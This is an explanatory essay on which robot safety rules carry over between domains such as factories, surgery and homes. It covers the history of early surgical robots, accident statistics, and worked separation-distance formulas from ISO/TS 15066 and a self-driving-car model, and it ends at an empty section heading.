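# Which robot safety rules transfer between application domains, and how to separate general rules from domain knowledge

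## What is a safety heuristic, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Many robot safety rules developed in one kind of workplace. A typical one is "stop when a person comes near". In a factory, this rule causes little disruption. The arm halts when a worker enters its area and starts again once the worker has left. The trade magazine ISHN, in its summary of the 2012 American standard for industrial robots, lists this as one of four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. A hospital robot that helps nurses turn patients in bed cannot follow the same rule, because it works beside people and would never do its job if it stopped whenever someone approached. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) draw much the same contrast between factory and hospital in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper.

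When a robot or its control software moves to a new setting, somebody has to decide which of its safety rules to keep. This is hard because a short rule rarely comes with the reasons for it.

### Hazard, risk and rules of thumb

An application domain is a type of robot use with its own tasks, people, surroundings and regulation, such as surgery, manufacturing or home help. Regulators set some of the boundaries between domains. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) classifies surgery, healthcare, consumer products, prosthetics and military applications as non-industrial uses of robots.

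ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines the basic vocabulary of risk. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

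A robot arm that swings at the same speed in a factory and a hospital is the same hazard in both, but harm is more likely and more severe in the hospital. A machine operator sees the arm coming and steps back, whereas a patient who has just had an operation cannot move away. A blow that would bruise the operator may also reopen the patient's wound.

The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society", so context is part of the definition. ISO/IEC also warn that risk is often easier to control at work, through training, protective procedures and required equipment, than in a home or a public place. Many industrial rules implicitly depend on that control.

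A safety heuristic is a practical rule that people expect to prevent harm in most cases without a full analysis of each one. The phrase has no settled definition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, contrasts "empirical safety heuristics" with two stronger kinds of support. A formal guarantee is a proof that a system stays within its constraints, given an explicit model of the world. Statistical support puts a bound on the probability of failure under stated assumptions. Empirical support means only that the system behaved well in the cases somebody tried.

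A formal guarantee, like a heuristic, stops applying when its assumptions no longer hold, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that proofs transfer better than heuristics. The difference that matters for transfer is that a proof has to state its assumptions, while a rule such as "stop when a person comes near" can leave them unstated.

### The four parts of a rule

Regulators have long distinguished a rule's purpose from its method. Penny, Eaton and colleagues, in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, give the example of a cliff. A goal-based regulation requires that people "shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff" and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive regulation requires a rail one metre high. The US National Academies similarly classify regulations for high-hazard industries by whether they require a means or an end.

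To analyse transfer, we need to add parameters and assumptions to the division between aim and means. The aim is the harm to avoid (people falling), and the means is the device or behaviour that avoids it (a rail). Parameters are the numbers inside the means, here one metre, and they can change while the form of the rule stays the same. Assumptions are the facts that make the means work. The rail rule has several unstated assumptions: visitors are too tall to slip under the rail, they do not climb, and the ground at the edge will hold a post. On a path used by families with toddlers, the same one-metre rail no longer prevents falls, because a toddler can slip under it.

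"Keep a safe distance from people" comes apart in the same way. Its aim is that the moving robot does not injure anyone. Its means is separation, which the robot maintains by slowing down as a person approaches and stopping before contact is possible. The parameters include the distance itself, the speed at which people walk and the time the robot needs to stop. (How engineers compute the distance is a matter for later.)

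The rule relies on many assumptions. It assumes that the sensors detect every person, including one lying on the floor, and that people approach at roughly the speed the designers expected. It also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless, which is true of an arm holding a gearbox over a bench but not of one holding a patient over a bed. Most importantly, it assumes that the task does not require touching anyone. Engineers are unlikely to record this assumption in a factory because it seems obvious there, but hospital tasks often require touching patients.

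Assumptions of this sort are domain-bound, meaning they hold in one domain but may fail in another. The justification for a general rule does not depend on facts specific to one domain. "Do not injure people" seems to be the clearest example, though even this aim varies somewhat between domains. A surgical robot cuts people on purpose, so its aim has to allow for injury that the treatment justifies. Tolerable harm differs between an operating theatre and a packing line, as expected from the definition of tolerable risk.

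### Three outcomes of a move

A safety rule may hold unchanged from one domain to another. Sermanet and colleagues give as one common-sense constraint that nobody should serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. This applies in a hospital canteen as much as in a private kitchen, because it depends on the human body and not on the setting. Another of their examples, that a knife should not point at a human, holds in both a kitchen and a warehouse but fails in an operating theatre, where a blade has to point at the patient. Transfer is therefore a relation between a rule and a pair of domains, and calling a rule "transferable" without naming the domains tells the reader very little.

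A rule may also transfer but need new parameters. Keeping a distance from people makes sense for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, but the people there include patients with walking frames and children who run, and a distance calculated for factory staff will be wrong for both. An engineer can easily correct it if someone kept the derivation and knows which number represents walking speed. If only the final distance was recorded in a configuration file, the next engineer can't tell that it depended on how fast people were expected to walk.

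In the worst case, following a rule defeats its purpose. Suppose the hospital robot has lifted a patient halfway when a nurse comes to help. If the robot backs away to restore the required distance, it follows the rule exactly but creates a new danger. ISO/IEC ask drafters of standards, in general terms, to watch for measures that reduce one risk but create another, intolerable one. Freezing is also a hazard on a ward because it may leave a patient without help, whereas in a factory it reduces output.

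Sermanet and colleagues give a purer example in a thought experiment. A robot that strictly obeys the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids injuring a human being, may refuse to perform a life-saving operation. Their amended rule keeps the aim of protecting people but replaces the flat prohibition with a requirement to minimise harm.

The outcome depends on which assumption fails. If the assumption only set a number, engineers just need to change the number. If the means cannot work without the assumption, they have to find another means to the same aim. For example, a robot that must touch people cannot keep its distance from them, but it can move slowly and press gently.

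### A new domain, a new task or a new body

A change of domain is easy to confuse with a change of task or of embodiment, which is the robot's physical body, including its shape, mass, actuators and sensors. If a factory arm that stacks boxes now has to open them with a blade, the task changes, but the workers, the hall and the regulations stay the same. If a two-legged robot takes over the stacking, the embodiment changes. If the original arm stacks boxes in a family's garage, only the domain changes.

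Research papers blur these distinctions because "domain" has several meanings. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on safe task planning with language models, the domains are four standard planning problems: Blocksworld, Ferry, Grippers and Spanner. Kim and colleagues use the word for broad robot skills (navigation, legged locomotion and manipulation), which they distinguish from robot platforms and from the sectors where companies deploy robots. A method that generalises "across domains" in either sense may never have been used outside a laboratory, and such a result is not evidence about whether the method would transfer from manufacturing to surgery.

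Kim and colleagues also ask which parts of a safety claim stay valid on a new robot, and they expect the answer to depend on the level of the rule. Semantic priors, such as avoiding humans or treating fragile objects with caution, "may transfer more readily than physical constraints". Engineers must work out spatial constraints again for the new robot's geometry, sensors, payload and tools. Claims about contact are even more specific to the robot, because they depend on details such as how far the gripper yields. A software update raises a similar problem on the same hardware, because a retrained model may produce different actions or trigger its alarms at different times.

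The survey argues for this ordering but does not test it by experiment, and the ordering concerns a change of robot body. It may well reverse for a change of domain. If the same arm moves from a factory to a hospital ward, its geometry, gripper and stopping time stay the same, but a person's presence means something different. The survey gives "avoid humans" as an example of a rule that transfers easily between robots, yet that rule fails in a hospital.

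### Physical and semantic safety

The position paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, September 2026) defines a robot as physically safe as long as the physical state *s* of the robot and its environment never enters *U*, the set of unsafe states. The state includes positions, speeds and forces. Engineers have spent decades using this definition to build methods that give strong assurances for cars, drones and robot arms.

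Semantic safety depends on what objects, people and situations are. Sinha and colleagues give two examples: a robot gives a one-year-old a whole blueberry, and a robot drapes a blanket over a space heater. Recognizing these dangers requires knowing that small children can choke on blueberries and that heaters get hot, which measurements of position and force don't show. Nobody can write out the full set *U* for such cases, because the list of things that should not happen in a home is endless.

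Sinha and colleagues nevertheless place physical and semantic safety on a spectrum rather than in separate categories. Its two axes are how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the mistake and the harm. A collision is at the physical end because it is bad almost anywhere and hurts at once. The blanket is towards the semantic end because the danger follows from what a heater is for, and the fire may start long after the robot has left the room. They use a spectrum because the two kinds of safety overlap. A semantic mistake ends in physical harm, such as a burn or a fire, and physical safety often requires semantic understanding. A distance sensor can detect something 80 centimetres away, but whether the robot should back off depends on whether it is a passer-by or the patient the robot has come to help. The paper leaves open whether one set of methods could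 cover the whole range.

A rule's place on the spectrum indicates what a robot must perceive to follow it, but not where the rule is valid. Some rules at the semantic end are tied to a domain. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, an instruction to cut through a table leg with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. The peanut rule is just as semantic, but it holds wherever people eat.

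### Why the question matters now

For most of the history of robotics, robots and their safety rules stayed in the domain they were designed for. AI models are changing that. A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, so it can describe a scene and propose what a robot should do next. A vision-language-action model turns an instruction and the robot's observations directly into movements. Sinha and colleagues describe the generalist robot that developers hope this will lead to, a single system that cooks a meal, repairs a car and cares for a sick relative. Such a robot would move between domains several times a day without a safety engineer present.

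Further training on safe demonstrations does not necessarily make a robot model safe. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) trained a general-purpose model further on safe demonstrations of robot air hockey and ran it on a real arm. Without added safeguards, the model heavily violated limits such as not hitting the table, and the violations grew with more training. The violations stopped when the researchers added a layer that converts each proposed movement into a permitted one. Although this was one game on one robot, it shows that the layer depends on constraints written by someone who knows the table, the arm and the game. Tölle and colleagues concede that writing these constraints for every scene can be demanding, and they call a concept of safety that applies across robots, environments and tasks an open research question.

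*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the transfer of safety rules among the field's main unsolved problems. Weaknesses found on one type of robot often do not carry over to another, and protective measures are frequently made for a single robot, task or environment. The field has no widely adopted classification of failures that covers different platforms and no common stress tests. According to the survey, fixed rule sets also do not scale to generalist models that can put together new behaviours as they operate.

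Li and colleagues call for shared safety principles, common ways to represent unsafe states, and safety modules that sit between a robot's low-level control and its high-level instructions. They frame these needs mainly as a problem of embodiment. They discuss application domains through an example, the difficulty of applying lessons from warehouse robots to assistive humanoids, where the body, the task and the domain all change at once.

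## What had to change when factory robots were taken into surgery?

Robots have already moved from manufacturing to surgery once, as ordinary industrial arms without any AI. In 1985 a team from a medical centre in Long Beach, California, used a Puma, a standard factory arm made by Unimation, to help take tissue samples from brain tumours. Kwoh, Hou and colleagues (1988), in *A robot with improved absolute positioning accuracy*, describe the set-up. Davies (2000), in *A review of robotics in surgery*, explains how the surgeon worked with the arm and why the project ended. (Davies calls it a Puma 560, but Kwoh and colleagues, who used it, call it a Puma 200.)

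### A brain biopsy with the power off

To reach a deep brain tumour, surgeons traditionally put a rigid stereotactic frame on the patient's head and adjust it by hand until a guide points at the target. Kwoh's team let the robot hold the guide instead. The patient still wore a frame during a computed tomography (CT) scan, a three-dimensional X-ray. On the day of the operation, the team touched the robot's tip to the frame to match the robot's coordinates to those of the scan. The arm then moved slowly until its guide pointed at the tumour.

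At that point the team locked the arm and removed all power. The surgeon put a drill through the guide, made a small hole in the skull and pushed in the biopsy probe by hand. The guide let the tools move only along a single line and rotate around it. Kwoh and colleagues found this faster than working with a hand-adjusted frame, and more accurate once they had calibrated the robot.

According to Davies, factories had to keep industrial robots in a cage and switch them on only when everyone was outside. The biopsy team could not follow that rule, because the patient's head had to be within the robot's reach. Instead, they let the arm move under power only when no tool was in the patient, and kept the power off while the surgeon used the tools.

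This did not satisfy Westinghouse, which bought the arm's manufacturer, Unimation, shortly afterwards. Westinghouse refused to allow surgical use because the arm's design assumed a barrier between it and people. Stäubli, the next owner, took the same position, and Kwoh's work stopped despite encouraging results. Davies mentions no accident behind the refusal. Because somebody had kept track of the design assumption, the company could object when it no longer held.

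Davies argues that the unmodified arm "could be said to be used safely" because it was locked and unpowered during the procedure. He seems to be right about this procedure, but the manufacturer also had reason for caution. It could not check that every hospital would remove the power at the right moment, and the arm still had to move beside a patient's head before anyone locked it.

### Robodoc and the clamped patient

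Locking the arm works only if the surgeon does the cutting. Robodoc, a robot for hip replacements, mills a cavity in the thigh bone, and the surgeon then fits the metal stem of the artificial joint into it. To do this, Robodoc had to move a high-speed cutter under power inside the patient.

The Robodoc project began at IBM with a "Scara" industrial arm, whose joints swing mainly in the horizontal plane. A veterinary surgeon directed the first operations, which were on pet dogs. The developers then switched to an arm from the Japanese company Sanko-Seiki, and this time the manufacturer cooperated, building extra safety structures into the control system. Surgeons first used Robodoc on people in late 1991.

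Davies describes safeguards at every stage. Before the operation, the surgeon uses a planning program to place a model of the implant in a three-dimensional image of the hip, and checks the movements the program generates. In the operating theatre, staff clamp the leg to a framework on the robot's pedestal. Another clamp holds a pin in the bone, and the robot halts if the leg moves more than 2 millimetres relative to its stand. Force sensors on every joint and one at the wrist measure how hard the cutter is pushing, and the robot also halts if the force exceeds a preset level. A screen can show the movements as they happen.

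The force limit must allow contact with the patient, because the cutter has to press on bone. It separates the force that milling normally needs from a force that suggests something has gone wrong.

A milling robot on a production line can follow a fixed path because a fixture holds the metal part still. To let a surgical robot do the same with a patient, who can move, the engineers clamped the bone to the robot and added a sensor in case the clamp failed. Davies finds it unsurprising that both commercial robots that actively cut tissue at the time were for hips, where clamping works. Clamping doesn't solve the problem for soft tissue, which shifts and deforms as a tool pushes on it.

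When an assumption fails in a new domain, engineers can sometimes change the surroundings and keep the rule. With Robodoc, this had drawbacks. To match the scan to the patient's position, surgeons embedded small markers in the bone at the hip and knee, and patients complained of pain from the knee markers, a problem that doesn't arise when locating holes are drilled in a metal casting. Trials at three US centres between 1991 and 1994 also found that operations took longer, with more time under anaesthetic and more blood loss.

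The developers tried to do without the markers by touching the robot's tip to 20 or 30 points on the bone and fitting a surface through them. This spares the patient some pain but introduces a different risk, because the fit is statistical and its errors grow with distance from the points the robot touched.

### Adapting an industrial arm for medical use

Surgeons did eventually use a Stäubli arm on patients, as part of Orto-Maquet's hip-surgery system, Caspar. Davies describes the arm as a clean-room robot "fundamentally modified for orthopaedic surgery", and surgeons in Erlangen had used the system on 75 patients when he wrote. He reports Stäubli's refusal over the Puma in the same review, so the company probably objected to unmodified arms rather than to surgery itself.

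Engineers kept the accurate, repeatable movement and the strength to cut bone that made industrial arms attractive. They changed the speed, the sensing and the control system. A group in Grenoble, which used an industrial robot for brain surgery in a similar way to Kwoh, added gearboxes with a large reduction ratio so that the arm could move only slowly, a limit that holds even if the software fails.

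*Robotics transforming the operating room*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society, gives one researcher's list of changes to standard industrial designs, including redundant position sensing, a lower maximum speed, and a check of the robot's electrical safety and sterility, with a redesign if necessary. Sterility is unrelated to how the robot moves, and most factories don't have to consider it. Hospital staff can cover most of the arm with a sterile bag, but they have to sterilise the instruments. The usual method, an autoclave, tends to damage equipment more than gas or soaking does.

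Sensors can also become less reliable in an operating theatre. Surgeons cut and seal tissue with high-frequency electric current, which causes electromagnetic interference. Some developers recommend removing every source of interference from the room, but Davies thinks this is difficult to ensure, especially in an emergency. A sensor that worked well in a factory therefore needs testing again, even if nobody has changed it.

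Developers also had to provide different evidence. According to Davies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, required clear clinical benefits. Robodoc's supporters claimed that its cavities touched more than 98 per cent of the implant's stem, compared with typically 23 per cent in manual surgery. They expected the joints to perform better over time, but showing this would take 10 to 15 years. A hospital in Frankfurt introduced Robodoc in 1994 and had done more than 2,000 operations by the time of the review, while the developers were still preparing to apply for US approval. A surgical robot has to offer the patient a benefit in return for the risk, whereas a factory robot can be acceptable as long as the people near it are safe.

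Davies would prefer not to start from an industrial arm. His group at Imperial College London tried a Puma for prostate surgery in 1988 and had to mount two extra frameworks on it to cut the required shapes. He concluded that an arm with a large range of movement is intrinsically less safe than a machine with only the movement and force the task requires. The group built a dedicated robot and first used it on patients in April 1991. In a later version, Probot, a large floor-standing frame supports a small robot. Staff move the frame into place and lock it, and only the small robot operates under power.

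A dedicated machine can also run simpler software, which is easier to prove correct. *Prostatic resection*, a paper by Davies, Ng and Hibberd on their group's prostate robot, lists safe recovery from errors among the requirements for operating-theatre software.

Davies builds dedicated robots and gives no accident figures to support this design argument. Both hip systems that reached the market used modified industrial arms, and cutting bone takes more force than a deliberately weak robot could supply. The prostate suits a small robot unusually well because the pelvis holds it fairly still and removing the excess tissue does not require great accuracy. Whether to adapt an industrial arm or build a new robot may depend mostly on the tissue.

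### How robots hurt people in the two domains

Two studies of older US records show how much the typical harm differs. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. The main robot in those years was the da Vinci, which translates a surgeon's hand movements into movements of small instruments inside the patient. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) searched a national census of fatal work injuries for deaths that involved a robot.

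| | Surgery (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | Work (Layne) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2013 | 1992–2017 |
| People at risk | Mainly patients | Workers |
| Events | 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions | 41 deaths |
| Common circumstances | Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient (1,557); instruments sparked or their covers broke (1,111); instruments operated unintentionally or did not work (1,078) | A robot under its own power made contact with the worker (32); the robot was under maintenance (24) |
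| Exposure | About 1.75 million operations | Unknown |

In Layne's data, the typical victim was within reach of a powered robot with a fixed base. Twenty-four of the 41 died during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. In 1984, US government researchers investigated an earlier case in which the arm of a die-casting robot struck and killed a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off the power.

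The assumption that people stay outside the cage also fails in factories, because someone has to go in when a machine jams. For conventional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area and completely shutting down and locking out the power during non-routine work. Kwoh's team had done much the same at the operating table.

A fence would not prevent any of the common surgical malfunctions. Electrical arcing and broken instrument covers led to 193 injuries, such as burns, and falling pieces led to 119. The closest match to the factory hazard is unintended operation, with 52 injuries and two deaths, but this category also includes instruments that would not open or that the system failed to recognise. (The abstract puts the category at 8.6 per cent of reports and the detailed results at 10.1 per cent.)

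Alemzadeh and colleagues also read the reports of 86 deaths and 410 injuries up to 2012 by hand. The reports attributed half of the deaths to the inherent risks and complications of surgery and six to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The reports gave no cause for 27 of the deaths. Of the injuries, 62 per cent involved a device malfunction.

We can't tell from these numbers which domain is more dangerous. Dividing the 144 deaths by the number of operations gives roughly 8 per 100,000, but some of those patients would probably have died in conventional surgery too. Layne has no comparable figure for how many people worked near robots or for how long. The FDA database is also very incomplete. It contains about 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98 per cent of the reports, and a change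 in the manufacturer's reporting practice in 2012 may have raised the later counts.

Layne searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", and he believes the search missed some deaths. The descriptions also became more detailed over time, so the increase in deaths recorded as involving maintenance, from 8 in the first half of the period to 16 in the second, may reflect better records rather than a growing danger.

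A robot's good safety record in prostate surgery is weak evidence of how safe it will be in heart surgery. Between 2007 and 2013, reports recorded 52.2 deaths per 100,000 robotic operations in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery, against 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the operations in the first group are more complex and that the surgeons had less experience with robots there. The figures do not show how much of the difference the robot caused.

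Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, examined 77 severe accidents in OSHA's records for 2015 to 2022. They call for guards and sensors that can detect individual extremities, and for post-contact measures that focus on preventing finger amputations. A sensor that detects a whole person at the edge of a cell doesn't solve the problem of finger amputations.

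*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 injury claims, most of them minor. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent, and others came from falls or from strain, such as from lifting parts. At least 150 claims involved a caged robot and at least 202 an unpowered one, so neither a cage nor switching off the power prevents every injury. The yearly number of claims fell by about half, and Suresh and colleagues think safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts.

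They recommend safety standards for particular sectors or applications over universal ones. This is plausible, since tasks and surroundings differ, but they can't test it with their data because three quarters of the claims came from manufacturing and only 12 from healthcare and social assistance.

*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) covers FDA reports on robot-assisted hip replacements from 2017 to 2021. Of 546 events, 304 were hardware failures during the operation. A recent review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats Alemzadeh and colleagues' data on adverse events, which end in 2013, as the most comprehensive.

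### Which rules survived the move

The factory rules that kept robots separate from people and prohibited contact had to be dropped for surgery. Davies calls the safety cage used around factory robots "clearly inappropriate" for surgical ones. When he wrote, no generally agreed safety guidelines had replaced it, and he blamed the resulting uncertainty for suppliers' reluctance to offer commercial systems.

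Surgical engineers kept the rule of limiting the workspace but applied it differently. Instead of fencing people out of the robot's reach, as factories do, they shrink that reach so that the tool cannot touch tissue it should leave alone. They can do this mechanically, as in Probot or in Minerva, a brain-surgery robot from Lausanne that pushes its tools forward along a single axis.

Software can also set the limit. In Acrobot, a knee-surgery robot from Imperial College, the surgeon holds a lever next to the cutter and moves the arm by hand. The arm moves easily in the middle of the permitted region and resists more towards the edge. At the boundary, the control system holds the cutter's position firmly so that it cannot go further.

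In surgery, the boundary for the tool runs through the patient's body, so the surgical team has to derive it from that patient's scan. "Limit where the tool can go" is a general rule, but the limits are specific to each patient and only as accurate as the match between the scan and the patient. Davies considers this matching one of the greatest sources of error in robotic surgery.

The rule that a robot moves only while a person actively permits it, called human enabling, also carried over to surgery. Factory technicians hold an enabling switch when they program an arm from inside its cage. Acrobot has a similar "deadman's handle", and releasing it brings the robot and cutter to a safe state, although it is harder to define what is safe in the middle of an operation.

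The SPIE article describes redundant position sensing as a modification of standard industrial designs, so surgery demanded more of it than factories did. But the reason for it applies in every domain, because a single faulty sensor should not be enough to cause an injury. Davies gives an example from spinal surgery, where a sensor on a vertebra tells the surgeon how the bone shifts during drilling. If the sensor slips, the display shows the bone moving when it has not, and the surgeon has no time to check.

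Cutting the power before anyone works within the robot's reach also works in both factories and surgery, but only when the robot can do its job while standing still. This was possible for the 1985 biopsy because the arm only had to hold a guide, but Robodoc needed power because it had to move to mill bone.

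## Do safe distances and contact limits carry over?

Designers of a robot that works near people without a cage must decide how far away it has to stay and how hard it may touch someone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers both questions for industrial robots in its technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which engineers know as ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing such robots, incorporated most of the specification's content. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that methods engineers had treated as recommendations became mandatory as a result.

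The 2025 edition excludes medical and domestic uses, though ISO wrote in 2016 that the principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics". Developers of hospital or household robots can therefore borrow the calculations, but they have to work out which parts still apply. Most of the equations still apply because they describe motion and collisions, but many of the numbers are specific to the people and machines in a factory.

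### How far away a robot has to stay

The separation distance has to cover all the movement that can happen between the moment the sensors detect a person and the moment the robot stands still. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, go through the formula in ISO/TS 15066 term by term. With constant speeds and slightly simplified notation, it is:

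S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + D + C + Z

vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the robot takes to react, Tₛ is the time it then takes to stop, and D is the distance it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or other body part that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

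Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking, so the total is 0.89 metres before adding the allowances C and Z. If the person runs at 3 m/s instead, the total rises to 1.45 metres for the same robot.

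A new task can increase the safe distance more than a faster person does. If the same arm carries a patient, it may have to brake gently, say at 1 m/s² instead of the 3.3 m/s² in the example. It then takes one second and half a metre to stop, and the safe distance from someone walking towards it grows to 2.36 metres.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby people, gives 1.6 m/s as the default for a person's speed when the sensors do not measure it. The survey applies the formula to an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 0.004 seconds, and then takes 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres to stop. The result is only 0.236 metres, without the allowances for intrusion and for the person's position. The stopping distance looks too short, because an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s over 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres. That would bring the total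 to about 0.44 metres. Engineers who copy parameters from another project should check that they are consistent with each other.

ISO 13855, a general standard on where to place safeguards around machines, gives approach speeds for walking and arm movements. ISO (2010) describes these speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but says the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. That exclusion is reasonable in a workshop where running is against the rules, but children run in homes and shops, and a patient on a ward who loses balance may fall towards the robot.

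The intrusion allowance, C, also depends on who is present. BIS's *IS 16815 : 2019* (2019), the Indian edition of ISO 13855, includes body measurements and the possibility of someone reaching the danger zone undetected among the factors that determine a minimum distance. A beam at the height of an adult's thigh may miss a crawling child, and changing C cannot correct for a person the sensor does not detect.

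### Measuring people instead of assuming

ISO/TS 15066 also lets engineers calculate the distance continuously from the actual speeds of the robot and the person. In the example above, the required distance from a person standing still is only 0.25 metres. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach in the next few moments. These methods let a robot keep working about 0.2 metres from a person, provided that sensors measure the person's pose without interruption.

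This replaces one local assumption, a standard walking speed, with another, an unbroken view of the person. An unbroken view is easier to arrange around a workbench than in a room with curtains, beds and visitors.

Engineers can also fit safety zones to a particular workplace. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that runs at full speed when nobody is in an outer warning zone, slows in proportion as a person comes closer, and stops when the person enters an inner protective zone. The researchers track where people stand in one robot cell, map the busiest spots, and propose new zones, which they compare with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space. The method could be repeated anywhere, but the resulting zones are specific to that cell and the habits of the people in it.

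Himmelsbach and colleagues want the robot to distinguish people from driverless vehicles. They argue that a collision with a vehicle costs only money, so the robot can let vehicles come closer than people. They tested thermal cameras, which could detect a person up to 4 metres away, although clothing weakened the signal. Their argument depends on the vehicles carrying workpieces. In a hospital, the approaching vehicle may be a bed or a powered wheelchair with a patient under a blanket. A system that classified it as a machine would shorten the safe distance for someone who can't step aside.

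Engineers can also turn the formula around to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does this for a robot that brakes at a constant rate a:

v = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

With the numbers from the example and C set to zero, a robot 0.89 metres from a walking person may move at up to 1 m/s. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the limit falls to 0.55 m/s. At 0.16 metres from someone walking towards it, the robot must stand still, and at shorter distances the equation gives a negative speed. A robot that has to touch a patient therefore can't use this rule, whatever the walking speed or braking rate.

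Even within industry, the choice of formula depends on the machine. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* (2021), a paper from a European project on robot safety testing, gives the example of a robot arm on a mobile platform. ISO/TS 15066 requires the designers to account for how fast people approach, whereas ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, does not. The two documents also specify different contact forces.

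### The same calculation on the road

Car developers arrived at a similar formula independently of factory practice. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The authors, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, wanted a definition of careful driving that engineers could check mathematically. For a car that follows another car in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is:

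d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

The rear car drives at v₁ and the front car at v₂. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b₁ or more, while the front car brakes at b₂ or less. If the calculated distance is negative, the safe distance is zero.

For instance, suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it brakes and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car travels 25 metres before it stops, so the rear car has to stay at least 29.35 metres behind.

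| Part of the distance | Industrial robot | Car behind another car |
|---|---|---|
| Own movement before braking | Speed multiplied by reaction time | The same, plus extra distance in case the car is still accelerating |
| Own braking | The robot's braking distance | The car's braking distance at the weakest braking the rule permits |
| Movement of the other party | Added, because the person keeps walking towards the robot until it stops | Subtracted, because the front car keeps moving away while it brakes |
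| Measurement errors | Allowances for intrusion and position | Outside the formula, in a separate model of sensing |

Safe distances for robots and cars both have to include the distance the machine travels before it can stop. The formulas differ mainly in their assumptions about the other party. The robot formula assumes that a person may ignore the robot and walk straight into its path, but no faster than expected. The car formula assumes that the front car may brake suddenly, but no harder than b₂. For two cars driving towards each other, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add both stopping distances and assume that both drivers will brake, with the one on the wrong side braking harder. A factory robot's safe distance cannot depend on a worker cooperating in this way.

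Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends heavily on these parameters. If the front car brakes harder than b₂, the proof no longer holds and a crash becomes possible. If b₂ is set to infinity, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, which increases the distance in the example to 54.35 metres. They point out that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. The same trade-off applies indoors. A robot that had to allow for a sprinter at 10 m/s would need 4.25 metres in the earlier example and would hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

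*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following the lengthwise rules do not collide. The proof assumes that cars brake no harder than b₂, and it can't establish whether this is true of drivers in a particular city.

In the road model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only that a car never causes an accident and that it compensates for reasonable mistakes by others, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. This works where traffic law divides responsibility between trained drivers. It would be a poor standard for a household robot, because an injury to a toddler would be unacceptable even if the toddler caused it.

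### How fast a robot may touch someone

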